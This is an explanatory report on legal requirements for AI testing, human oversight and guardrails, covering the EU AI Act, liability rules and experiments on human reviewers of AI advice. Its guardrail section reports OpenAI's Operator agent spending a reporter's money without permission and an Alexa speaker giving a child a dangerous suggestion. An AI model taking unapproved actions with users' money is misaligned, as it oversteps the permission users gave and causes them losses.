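# Mandatory testing, human oversight and guardrails for AI: the legal proposals and the evidence that they reduce harm

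## What the law can require, and how a requirement could prevent harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read medical scans, screen job applicants, steer cars and hold long conversations with teenagers, and when they go wrong people can lose money, a job or their lives. Lawmakers have responded in part by telling the companies that build or use these systems to take precautions, mostly quality assurance, human oversight and guardrails. A legislature can make a precaution compulsory before a company sells or uses a system, or leave the choice to the company and reward compliance with protection from lawsuits. Neither approach reduces harm by itself, because a company can meet a requirement in full and still injure as many people as before. A badly designed requirement can even add mistakes.

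### Three kinds of precaution

Quality assurance means planned testing, documentation and monitoring to find and fix faults before and after a system's release. For example, the maker of software that looks for bleeding in head scans might run it on old scans with known diagnoses, record where it failed, and keep checking the error rate once hospitals start using it.

Human oversight is the work of a person assigned to monitor an AI system and correct, override or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who fixes the errors in an AI-written report on a particular patient. The paper emphasizes "assigned" because an organization has to name and train the overseer and give that person time for the job.

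A guardrail is a limit that a company builds into a system or into the way people use it, such as a refusal, an age check or a referral to a crisis line. In December 2021 an Amazon Alexa speaker suggested that a child in Colorado plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. Amazon soon added a guardrail by releasing an update to block similar answers, according to Haykel (2025) in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

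None of these measures is enough on its own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains why testing falls short for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Their makers design them to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions they might take, and most users can't afford thorough tests of long sequences. Somebody therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it runs. Guardrails can fail too. OpenAI had given its experimental agent Operator a safeguard against taking irreversible steps without permission, but in February 2025, Haykel recounts, Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without asking.

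Human oversight is the hardest of the three to define, because the term covers arrangements that have little in common. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person who must approve a decision before it takes effect from one who watches a system that runs by default and can stop or change what it does. It calls only the second person an overseer, and only if they are also prepared and able to step in. By that definition, an official who clicks "approve" all day without thinking is part of the process but not an overseer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. A statute can grant the power and, with more effort, the information, but it is much harder to make someone pay attention by law.

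### Permission to sell, or protection in court

A condition of deployment is a requirement that a company must meet before it may lawfully sell or use an AI system. A regulator enforces it and can act before anyone gets hurt. The European Union's AI Act largely works this way. The duty may fall on the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, or on the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys scan-reading software, for example, is a deployer, and its position is very different from that of the provider that wrote the software.

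A liability shield is a rule that protects a company from some or all lawsuits if it has met stated requirements. A court applies it when an injured person sues. Bills in Illinois and California would create shields for AI developers. Haykel calls ordinary liability the "stick" and the shield the "carrot". The drawback of a shield is that companies can choose not to meet its requirements. A company will compare the cost of the requirements with the cost of the lawsuits it expects to lose. If it expects to lose none, it gains nothing from the shield. How strongly a shield encourages companies to meet the requirements therefore depends on the underlying liability law.

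For AI, most of that law is the law of negligence, the failure to use reasonable care. The Ninth Circuit's *6.3 FELA—Negligence Defined*, a model jury instruction for US federal courts, describes reasonable care as what reasonably prudent people would do in similar circumstances to avoid injuring themselves or others. Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal user. The developer was negligent if it failed to test for that when a prudent developer would have, but if it tested properly and still missed the fault, it was not negligent and the user's family bears the loss.

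Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) describes two forms. Commercial sellers are strictly liable for injuries from defective products, and anyone who engages in an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable for the foreseeable harm. It is unsettled whether either form applies to AI in the United States. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that negligence is the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers, and that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

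Negligence claims over AI development are difficult because courts judge care against a standard, and Haykel points out that clear standards for AI development do not exist yet. A law that lists required tests would give judges a standard for judging developers, even if the law doesn't mention lawsuits.

Rebuttable presumptions are also important in these bills. Justia's *rebuttable presumption* defines one as a fact that a court accepts as true until someone proves it false. A law could protect developers from liability, for example, by presuming that a developer with a valid safety audit took reasonable care. An injured person could still win, but would have to produce evidence against the presumption, such as internal messages in which engineers admit that the audit missed a known fault. A conclusive presumption is much stronger. Under the evidence rules in the Hawaii State Legislature's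 *ARTICLE III. PRESUMPTIONS*, a judge or jury must accept it however strong the opposing evidence, so the same audit would settle the question of care.

Presumptions can also favor the injured person. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, if a claimant shows that a product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to guard against the damage in question, the court presumes that the product was defective, according to a European Parliament summary. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). The directive makes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money that the agent loses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). EU lawmakers still disagreed in October about whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies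 clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The choice between the two routes depends partly on how each affects a company's willingness to look for risks. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, at a time when society depends on them to discover those risks. He concludes that regulation before release is urgently needed, with government bodies or neutral experts checking the developers' work. Supporters of liability shields have much the same worry, but they would remove the threat of lawsuits so that companies can be open about risks. One objection to shields is "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an outside audit to escape liability. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from a US government agency, cites a warning about this practice. The agency's own view was that audits and disclosures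 can inform liability cases but do not replace liability rules.

### From a rule to an injury that does not happen

A legal requirement can prevent an injury only if four conditions hold. The rule must cover the system that would have caused the injury. The company must comply. Compliance must change the system or how it is used, which includes keeping it off the market. And that change must prevent the injury.

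A rule's effect can shrink quickly even when no step between the requirement and the prevented harm is especially weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain type of AI system injures 1,000 people a year and that a new rule covers the systems behind 500 of those injuries. Companies that comply account for 400 of the 500. Compliance changes the systems behind 200 of the 400, and the changes prevent 30% of those 200 injuries. The rule then prevents 60 of the original 1,000 injuries. A survey in which 80% of companies reported compliance would not establish the figure of 400, because the companies that ignore a rule may well cause more than their share of the injuries.

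The laws, bills and experiments that follow therefore need to be judged one link at a time, because evidence about one link is of little use in judging the next. An official who approves everything without reading it complies with a sign-off rule but changes nothing. Operator's safeguard did change the system, but it failed to stop the egg purchase.

Statistics can also describe different links between a requirement and a reduction in harm. Deaths, injuries, wrongful refusals of a job or a loan, and money lost are measures of harm, but they are evidence of a rule's effect only when there is a credible estimate of what would have happened without it. Recalls, compliance rates and test scores are proxies, which are easier to collect but can mislead. More recalls may mean that products got worse or that companies started looking harder for faults. A high compliance rate doesn't establish that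 the rule reduced harm. A test score describes only how the system did on that test's questions on the day it was tested.

There is some agreement, at least for human oversight, that a measure should be judged by its effect on harm. Gaube and colleagues assess the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The EU's data protection supervisor likewise asks for a tangible, positive effect on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). But nobody has settled how large the effect must be because, as Baum and Laux put it, there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

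### When a reviewer makes things worse

The last link can also increase harm, because a human reviewer who corrects an AI system's errors will sometimes overrule it when it was right. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, and the reviewer fixes every error they catch, review reduces harm only when the reviewer catches more errors than they introduce by overruling correct outputs.

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. A human reviewer notices and corrects 40% of those errors (the reviewer's catch rate), which leaves 300. The reviewer also overrides 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 285 errors. The total is 585 wrong decisions, 85 more than without a reviewer.

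Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The reviewer reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*. In the example, the reviewer corrects 2% of all outputs but wrongly overrides 2.85%, so errors increase. For the reviewer to reduce errors, the catch rate would have to rise above 57% with wrong overrides still at 3%, or wrong overrides would have to fall below about 2.1% with the catch rate still at 40%.

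| Reviewer | Errors left | Errors added | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Catches 40%, wrongly overrides 3% | 300 | 285 | 585 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly overrides 3% | 200 | 285 | 485 |
| Catches 40%, wrongly overrides 2% | 300 | 190 | 490 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly overrides 6% | 200 | 570 | 770 |

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise, to distinguish a reviewer's sensitivity from their response bias. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell errors from correct outputs. Response bias is how readily the reviewer reports an error, given the same evidence. Telling reviewers to be more vigilant may change only their bias, in which case they catch more errors but also overrule more correct decisions. A legislature that wants a better result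 has to raise sensitivity, for instance by giving reviewers better information or more time per case.

Whether a human reviewer helps or does harm depends partly on how often the system is wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct decisions reduces total errors only if the system gets more than about 7% of decisions wrong. Over 10,000 decisions, this reviewer would cut the errors from 1,000 to 870 if the system is wrong 10% of the time, but raise them from 100 to 357 if it is wrong 1% of the time. A review requirement that made sense when a legislature passed it can therefore become harmful as the software improves, even if the reviewers do their job as well as before.

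Experiments that combine people and AI show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled more than 100 studies and found that combining the two helped when the human alone outperformed the AI alone and hurt when the AI alone did better. Their *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI and found that the combination beat the human alone by about half a standard deviation. Across the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell about a third of a standard deviation short of whichever was better alone. The relevant comparison depends on the decision. A hospital that gives its doctors an AI tool should compare them with doctors who don't have one, while a legislature that puts a doctor in charge of an AI tool should compare the pair with the tool alone. These averages cover very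 different tasks, few of which resemble a legal duty to oversee, so each arrangement should be measured separately.

The share of errors a reviewer catches can overstate how useful the reviewer is, so a measurement also needs the share of correct answers it wrongly rejects. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested AI models, not people, as reviewers of AI answers. A model that reviewed its own work detected the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct and produced no significant gain in accuracy. A reviewer from a different family of models detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain.

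*EduPanel* (2026) reports both rates for human experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. If reviewers with these rates checked the 10,000 decisions above and acted on every alarm, they would remove 220 errors and add 950. They would reduce the total number of errors only if the system was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. But the experts often did not act on their alarms. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. This small difference is a good reason to treat error detection as another proxy.

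The original example assumes for simplicity that a system error and a wrong override do equal damage. If a system error does ten times as much, as a missed hemorrhage might compared with an unnecessary second scan, the reviewer is well worth having. The system's 500 errors do 5,000 units of damage without review, and the total with review is 3,285. Review breaks even when a system error does about 1.4 times the damage of a wrong override. If a wrong override does more damage than a system error, the case for review is weaker than in the original example.

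A legislature can also change which decisions the reviewer sees. Suppose the system can pick out the 1,000 decisions it is least sure of, and these contain 300 of its 500 errors. If the reviewer checks only those, and still catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct decisions, the review removes 120 errors and adds 21, so the total falls from 500 to 401. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, though they treat that finding as exploratory. A law that requires a person to review every decision would rule out this arrangement.

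## The European Union's AI Act: testing, quality management and human oversight before sale

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, makes testing, quality management and human oversight conditions of deployment for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include safety-related parts of regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, and stand-alone systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an estimate by the European Commission, the EU's executive, that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

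The high-risk duties have not yet applied to any company. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and the first now start in December 2027. There are therefore no data on whether they reduce harm, but following one system through the requirements can show where they could fail.

### A hiring tool before it goes on sale

Suppose a software company develops a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for interview. The company is the provider under the Act, which lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. Because the tool profiles people, it is high-risk whatever the company concludes about it. Providers can exempt some other listed systems by documenting their own assessment that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in this exemption, because no authority reviews the assessment before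 launch and even a tool that only supports a human decision can influence that decision.

The company also can't avoid the duties by leaving the final choice to a recruiter. According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), the Commission's draft covers tools that materially influence an employment decision, even if a human makes it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

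Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the tool's life. The company has to identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to a level it judges acceptable. A hiring tool, for example, might rank women or older applicants lower for reasons unrelated to the job. The company must also test the tool before sale, against metrics and thresholds it chose beforehand. The Act gives no figures for these, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it has no specific guidance on how much unequal treatment is unacceptable. One company could decide that women must reach interview at 80% or more of the men's rate, and another could set the minimum at 95%.

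Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures on 13 subjects, including design control, data management, incident reporting and testing before, during and after development. The company must also record which managers are responsible for each part. A smaller company can have a simpler system but must provide the same level of protection.

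### Who checks the provider

Before sale, the company must show that the tool meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Article 43 of the Act provides for two kinds. In internal control, the company assesses itself. In the other kind, a notified body, which is an outside organization that a national authority has approved, examines the company's quality management system and technical documentation.

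The hiring tool goes through internal control. Under the European Union's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), the company checks its own quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the Act's requirements. It also checks that its design process and its monitoring of the tool after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to run the tool or look at its test results before employers start using it, whereas New York City requires an independent bias audit of some hiring software.

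Most other stand-alone systems are also assessed without outsiders. Only biometric ones currently involve outside assessors, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. For AI inside a regulated product, the maker follows its own industry's assessment procedure, which may involve an outsider.

Providers can make the assessment easier by following a harmonized standard, a technical specification that European standards organizations write at the Commission's request and the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers of biometric systems that apply the standards may also assess their systems themselves instead of going to a notified body. Makers of some products can also do without an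 outside assessor under their industry's rules, but only if they have applied standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The standards will therefore determine much of what the Act's general wording means in practice, as well as how much outside checking takes place. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission in late November to be more open about how the standards are developed.

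Article 43(6) of the AI Act lets the Commission require assessment by notified bodies, instead of self-assessment, for hiring tools and the other stand-alone uses. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment has prevented or minimized risks and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra work. Judging the first requires outcome data that nobody can collect until the duties apply.

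### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the other precautions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article in full.

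Article 14 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A recruiter who oversees the hiring tool should be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its rankings correctly. The recruiter must also be able to disregard or reverse a ranking, and to stop the tool. If the tool ranks a strong candidate 48th out of 50 because it can't read a foreign diploma, the recruiter needs to know about that weakness and have a way to move the candidate back up.

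The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first time EU law has named a cognitive bias. The Act names no other, although people also show the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. An overseer with that tendency would override too many correct outputs.

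The employer that buys the tool is its deployer and has separate duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't specify how many applications a recruiter may review in an hour or how much training is enough. A more general AI literacy duty, which already applies, became weaker in July. Companies must now support their staff in developing knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any specific level of it.

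Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification (recognizing people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera feed with a watch list). The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The effect of a second checker depends on whether the two people check the match "separately". Suppose, with invented numbers, that each checker rejects 40% of false matches and 3% of true ones. Out of 100 false matches, a single checker lets 60 through. Two checkers who judge independently let 36 through, but they also reject about 6% of true matches. If the second checker sees that a colleague has confirmed the match and simply agrees, 60 false matches still get through, even though the deployer pays for two people. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate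 in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

### Automation bias and the workplace

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticise Article 14 for giving the duty on automation bias to the provider, which they argue is the wrong company, or at least not the only right one. The provider controls the design of the screen, the information on it and the instructions, all of which affect how readily people follow the system. But psychologists have linked automation bias to many other causes, including tiredness, workload, the complexity of the task, training and whether the person has to answer for the result. Employers control most of these. For example, warnings on every page of the hiring tool will make little difference to a recruiter who has 400 applications to clear by Friday.

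Article 26, which covers the employer, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could still plausibly read it together with Article 14, so that "necessary competence, training, and authority" would include whatever the employer can do about the bias. Writing the duty into the law would be safer, but in 2025 they thought the EU was unlikely to amend the Act soon. They hoped instead that the standards would refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the duty could change as psychologists learn more. The EU did amend the Act a year later, but left Article 14 as it was.

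Laux and Ruschemeier also expect providers to meet the duty by adding a paragraph to the manual that says automation bias exists. A provider that takes the duty more seriously could lead overseers to doubt correct outputs, because the Act penalizes too much trust in the system but not too little. The resulting wrong overrides would harm the employer and the applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this harm in order to keep decisions in human hands. That choice is defensible if human control has value in itself, but poor if the aim is fewer wrong decisions.

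### Checklist or measured performance

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but the Act does not specify how to prove this. Langer and colleagues describe two possibilities at opposite ends of a range. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the overseer has been told about automation bias and has had training, and that the system has a stop button. This is cheap, and companies already know how to do it. But a recruiter could meet every item on the list and still approve the tool's rankings without reading them.

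The alternative is to measure how well overseers perform by having them monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. For example, an employer could plant known errors among the hiring tool's rankings, then count how many the recruiters fix and how many correct rankings they wrongly change. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has run an experiment on whether overseers correct a faulty system, so the approach is feasible.

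Experiments are also expensive. Langer and colleagues note that they need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Nobody knows whether a company should repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff. The researchers suggest running an experiment only where the checklist leaves the answer unclear. But a checklist will seldom look unclear, because a company can arrange to tick every box. It would make more sense to require experiments where the possible harm is greatest, or after complaints.

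Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 already requires oversight to be effective, so a provider whose warnings don't work has not complied, however many it gives. They admit this would be hard to enforce. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since a careful recruiter can make the same mistake, and recreating the situation as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the conditions of the work. For example, if the logs show that a recruiter approved 200 rankings in ten minutes, an expert could say with some confidence that the recruiter wasn't reading them.

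A further problem is that an experiment can count how often overseers correct errors only after someone has decided what counts as an error, and people may disagree about that. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in which a hiring tool's provider treats selection as unfair if one group's rate falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test. With groups this small, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer may still look at the candidates and conclude that the selection was fair, and a court would apply discrimination law, which has relied less on such statistics.

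Until standards answer some of these questions, companies don't know what they have to do, and Langer and colleagues expect this uncertainty to be hardest on small firms. Almost any arrangement could also pass as compliant, because a company can always explain afterward why its form of oversight was the best available.

### The delay

The lack of standards was also the main official reason for postponing the duties. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2027 for those embedded in products. An amending regulation moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Its recitals attribute the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up enforcement authorities. They add that keeping the old dates would have raised companies' costs too much. Two law firms that advise companies on the Act give similar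 accounts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls technical standards a major challenge that helped drive the extension, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that many of the standards, guidelines and assessment procedures were still unfinished in July.

The case for delaying Article 14 is fairly strong, because little was known about what effective oversight requires. The case is weaker for duties that an employer can meet without a technical standard, such as keeping logs for six months or telling applicants that it uses a high-risk system. The EU postponed those duties too. According to the recitals, the changes leave the level of protection intact. That is hard to accept, because someone who applies for a job in 2027 would have had these protections under the old timetable.

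Another objection is that the amended Act exempts systems launched before the relevant date until their design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A company that launches its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without a conformity assessment, and employers could use it without the Article 26 duties. The exemption also gives the company a reason not to redesign the tool, even if a redesign would make it fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but there is no such deadline for private employers.

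The new dates don't depend on whether the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, companies and regulators will face the same problem in December 2027, and lawmakers will again be under pressure to postpone the duties. If the duties start on time, the first useful data on stand-alone systems could appear in 2028. Researchers could then compare tools covered by the duties with older ones that aren't, although they would have to allow for other differences between new and old software.

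In the meantime, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives job applicants some protection by restricting decisions that a machine makes on its own. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a Court of Justice ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring system. The court held that a lending decision counts as automated if it rests decisively on the score, even when a bank employee can decide otherwise. By the same reasoning, an employer whose recruiters always follow the ranking may already be breaking the GDPR, and may still be breaking it after complying with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. But an outsider can hardly ever prove whether a human really made the decision.

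### Compensation

A large company that breaks the AI Act's high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the fine doesn't compensate injured people, who have to sue under some other law. The Commission had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to get evidence about AI systems in civil cases. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), it dropped the proposal from its work program on February 11, 2025 and has not replaced it.

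That leaves the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The original text said after December 9, while the old directive covered products marketed before December 9, so neither would have covered a product that went on sale that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

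Under the new directive, a breach of the AI Act could also help an injured person prove that a product was defective. Suppose an AI system meant to stop a lift's doors from closing on people fails, and the doors break a passenger's arm. The court would presume a defect if the passenger showed a breach of a safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries. Skipping the tests in Article 9 might be such a breach, though courts would have to decide which of the Act's duties count. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption. The passenger could also ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which could include the risk assessments and test records that the AI Act requires. If the manufacturer didn't hand it over, the court would presume a defect. However, the high-risk duties won't help a claimant before they apply, and they may never help someone injured by an older, exempt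 system.

Compliance helps the manufacturer much less than a breach helps the claimant. A court takes safety requirements into account when it decides whether a product was defective, so a good compliance record is useful evidence. But under the directive, compliance excuses a manufacturer only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. If the lift's maker did everything the AI Act requires and the doors still closed on the passenger, the maker is normally liable. It could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but member states may restrict this defense.

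The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does little for the people whom the hiring tool might harm. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not the loss of a job offer. Its recitals state that discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. A woman whom the tool wrongly ranked last would have to sue under discrimination law or another national rule, without the directive's presumptions or its right to see the company's evidence.

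## Experiments on whether human overseers correct a faulty system

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on people to notice and correct errors made by high-risk systems. Researchers can test whether people do this by giving them advice from a system with known faults. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, ran such a test with recruiters and bankers, who followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one. In a Wisconsin courtroom, however, a judge did better than the risk score provided as advice.

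### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the JRC experiment. In February 2023 the researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to serve as job and loan applicants whose real performance could be measured. As a stand-in for a job, each person spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a loan of 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 units, and chose how much, if any, to repay. The average applicant completed 61 sums and repaid 108 units.

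The researchers then trained AI systems to predict which applicants would do well. The discriminatory version, which they call "generic", used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair version left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals worked without advice, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the discriminatory one. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. Professionals with a system saw its overall grade for each applicant and its grade for each characteristic. The researchers also told them whether relying on their system might lead them to discriminate.

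Even when a system strongly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one. In signal detection terms, they were very ready to reject advice but showed almost no sensitivity to whether it was biased. They also rated the discriminatory system no less fair than the other, although the researchers had told them how it worked.

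*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), an earlier conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Article 14 warns overseers only about automation bias, so its warning does not cover the aversion found in this study.

The advice still had some effect on who was chosen. Without it, the professionals on average favored women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared. The JRC's accounts differ on how the discriminatory system affected gender bias. The conference paper says it turned the preference for women into discrimination against them, while the detailed results in the later report say it reduced bias against men overall but made male professionals biased against women.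 Both say it made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair system did not reduce German professionals' bias against Italians, because the screen still showed nationality even though the advice left it out.

The experiment also measured who made the best choices. The lending figures are the average units repaid on a loan of 100, and the hiring figures are the average number of sums the chosen applicant completed.

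| Task and system | Professional alone | System alone | Professional with system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, discriminatory | 109.1 | 119.8 | 109.8 |
| Lending, fair | 109.1 | 114.9 | 107.2 |
| Hiring, discriminatory | 59.1 | 64.8 | 59.9 |
| Hiring, fair | 59.1 | 61.2 | 59.9 |

The machine alone did best in every row. Professionals without advice did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, and advice didn't help. The discriminatory system chose better performers than the fair one, so an employer that cared only about results would have had reason to prefer it. But in lending, even the fair system earned clearly more than the professionals, so following its advice without review would have produced better returns while ignoring gender and nationality.

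The study probably overstates the machine's lead, however, because the researchers trained the systems on the same group of applicants from which the professionals later chose and didn't test them on a separate group. Systems usually perform better on people they were trained on than on new ones.

### What the professionals said, and what the task left out

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with some of them. The interviewees generally saw their job as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most didn't know whether their company had any organized way to prevent discrimination by AI systems. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had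 turned out well.

Thirteen volunteers can't represent the other 1,398 participants, but the interviews suggest that a recruiter who spots a biased ranking may still have good reason to leave it alone if the employer rewards filling posts quickly. Better screens and warnings wouldn't solve that problem.

The experiment was limited as a test of oversight because it paid professionals for choosing high performers and gave them no separate reward for preventing discrimination. It therefore measured how people use advice, which is only part of what happens when an organization assigns someone to protect applicants' rights. The stakes were also low. Recruiters earned about €6 on average, and nobody met an applicant, had to explain a decision or risked a lawsuit. The professionals found the setup relevant to their work but objected to the choice of characteristics and the way the system presented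 its advice.

People sometimes follow biased advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen résumés with simulated AI systems that preferred candidates of a particular race. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. With a biased system, they favored the same group as the system up to 90% of the time. This experiment and the previous one used different tasks and kinds of participants, so it is hard to say why one group followed the advice and the other didn't. Neither group provided the protection that a law on human oversight is supposed to guarantee, because reviewers in this experiment mostly adopted the system's bias, while those in the previous one mostly replaced the system's judgment with their own, including their own biases.

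### Checking figures from company reports

Errors in reviewing hiring decisions are hard to count because those decisions rarely have one right answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with definite answers instead. The researchers asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had in fact written these figures themselves to control the errors.

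Each person checked ten suggestions. The researchers used the first three to test whether early impressions matter and scored only the other seven, of which four were wrong. People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of the errors in which the system had garbled a number, and about 77% of those in which it had copied a real number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that couldn't be recognized without understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who didn't know how companies account for purchased electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it.

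This matters for laws that require overseers to have "competence". A reviewer without special knowledge can catch a typing error, but mistakes that take expertise to spot are often the ones that software can't catch more cheaply.

People judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly. Accepting every suggestion would have been right only three times out of seven (43%), so people reviewing the system's suggestions did better than the system alone. The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped people. The improvement also depended on the system's high error rate. A reviewer who judges two-thirds of suggestions correctly, whether the suggestions are right or wrong, improves on a system only if it is wrong more than a third of the time, and few companies would buy a system that inaccurate.

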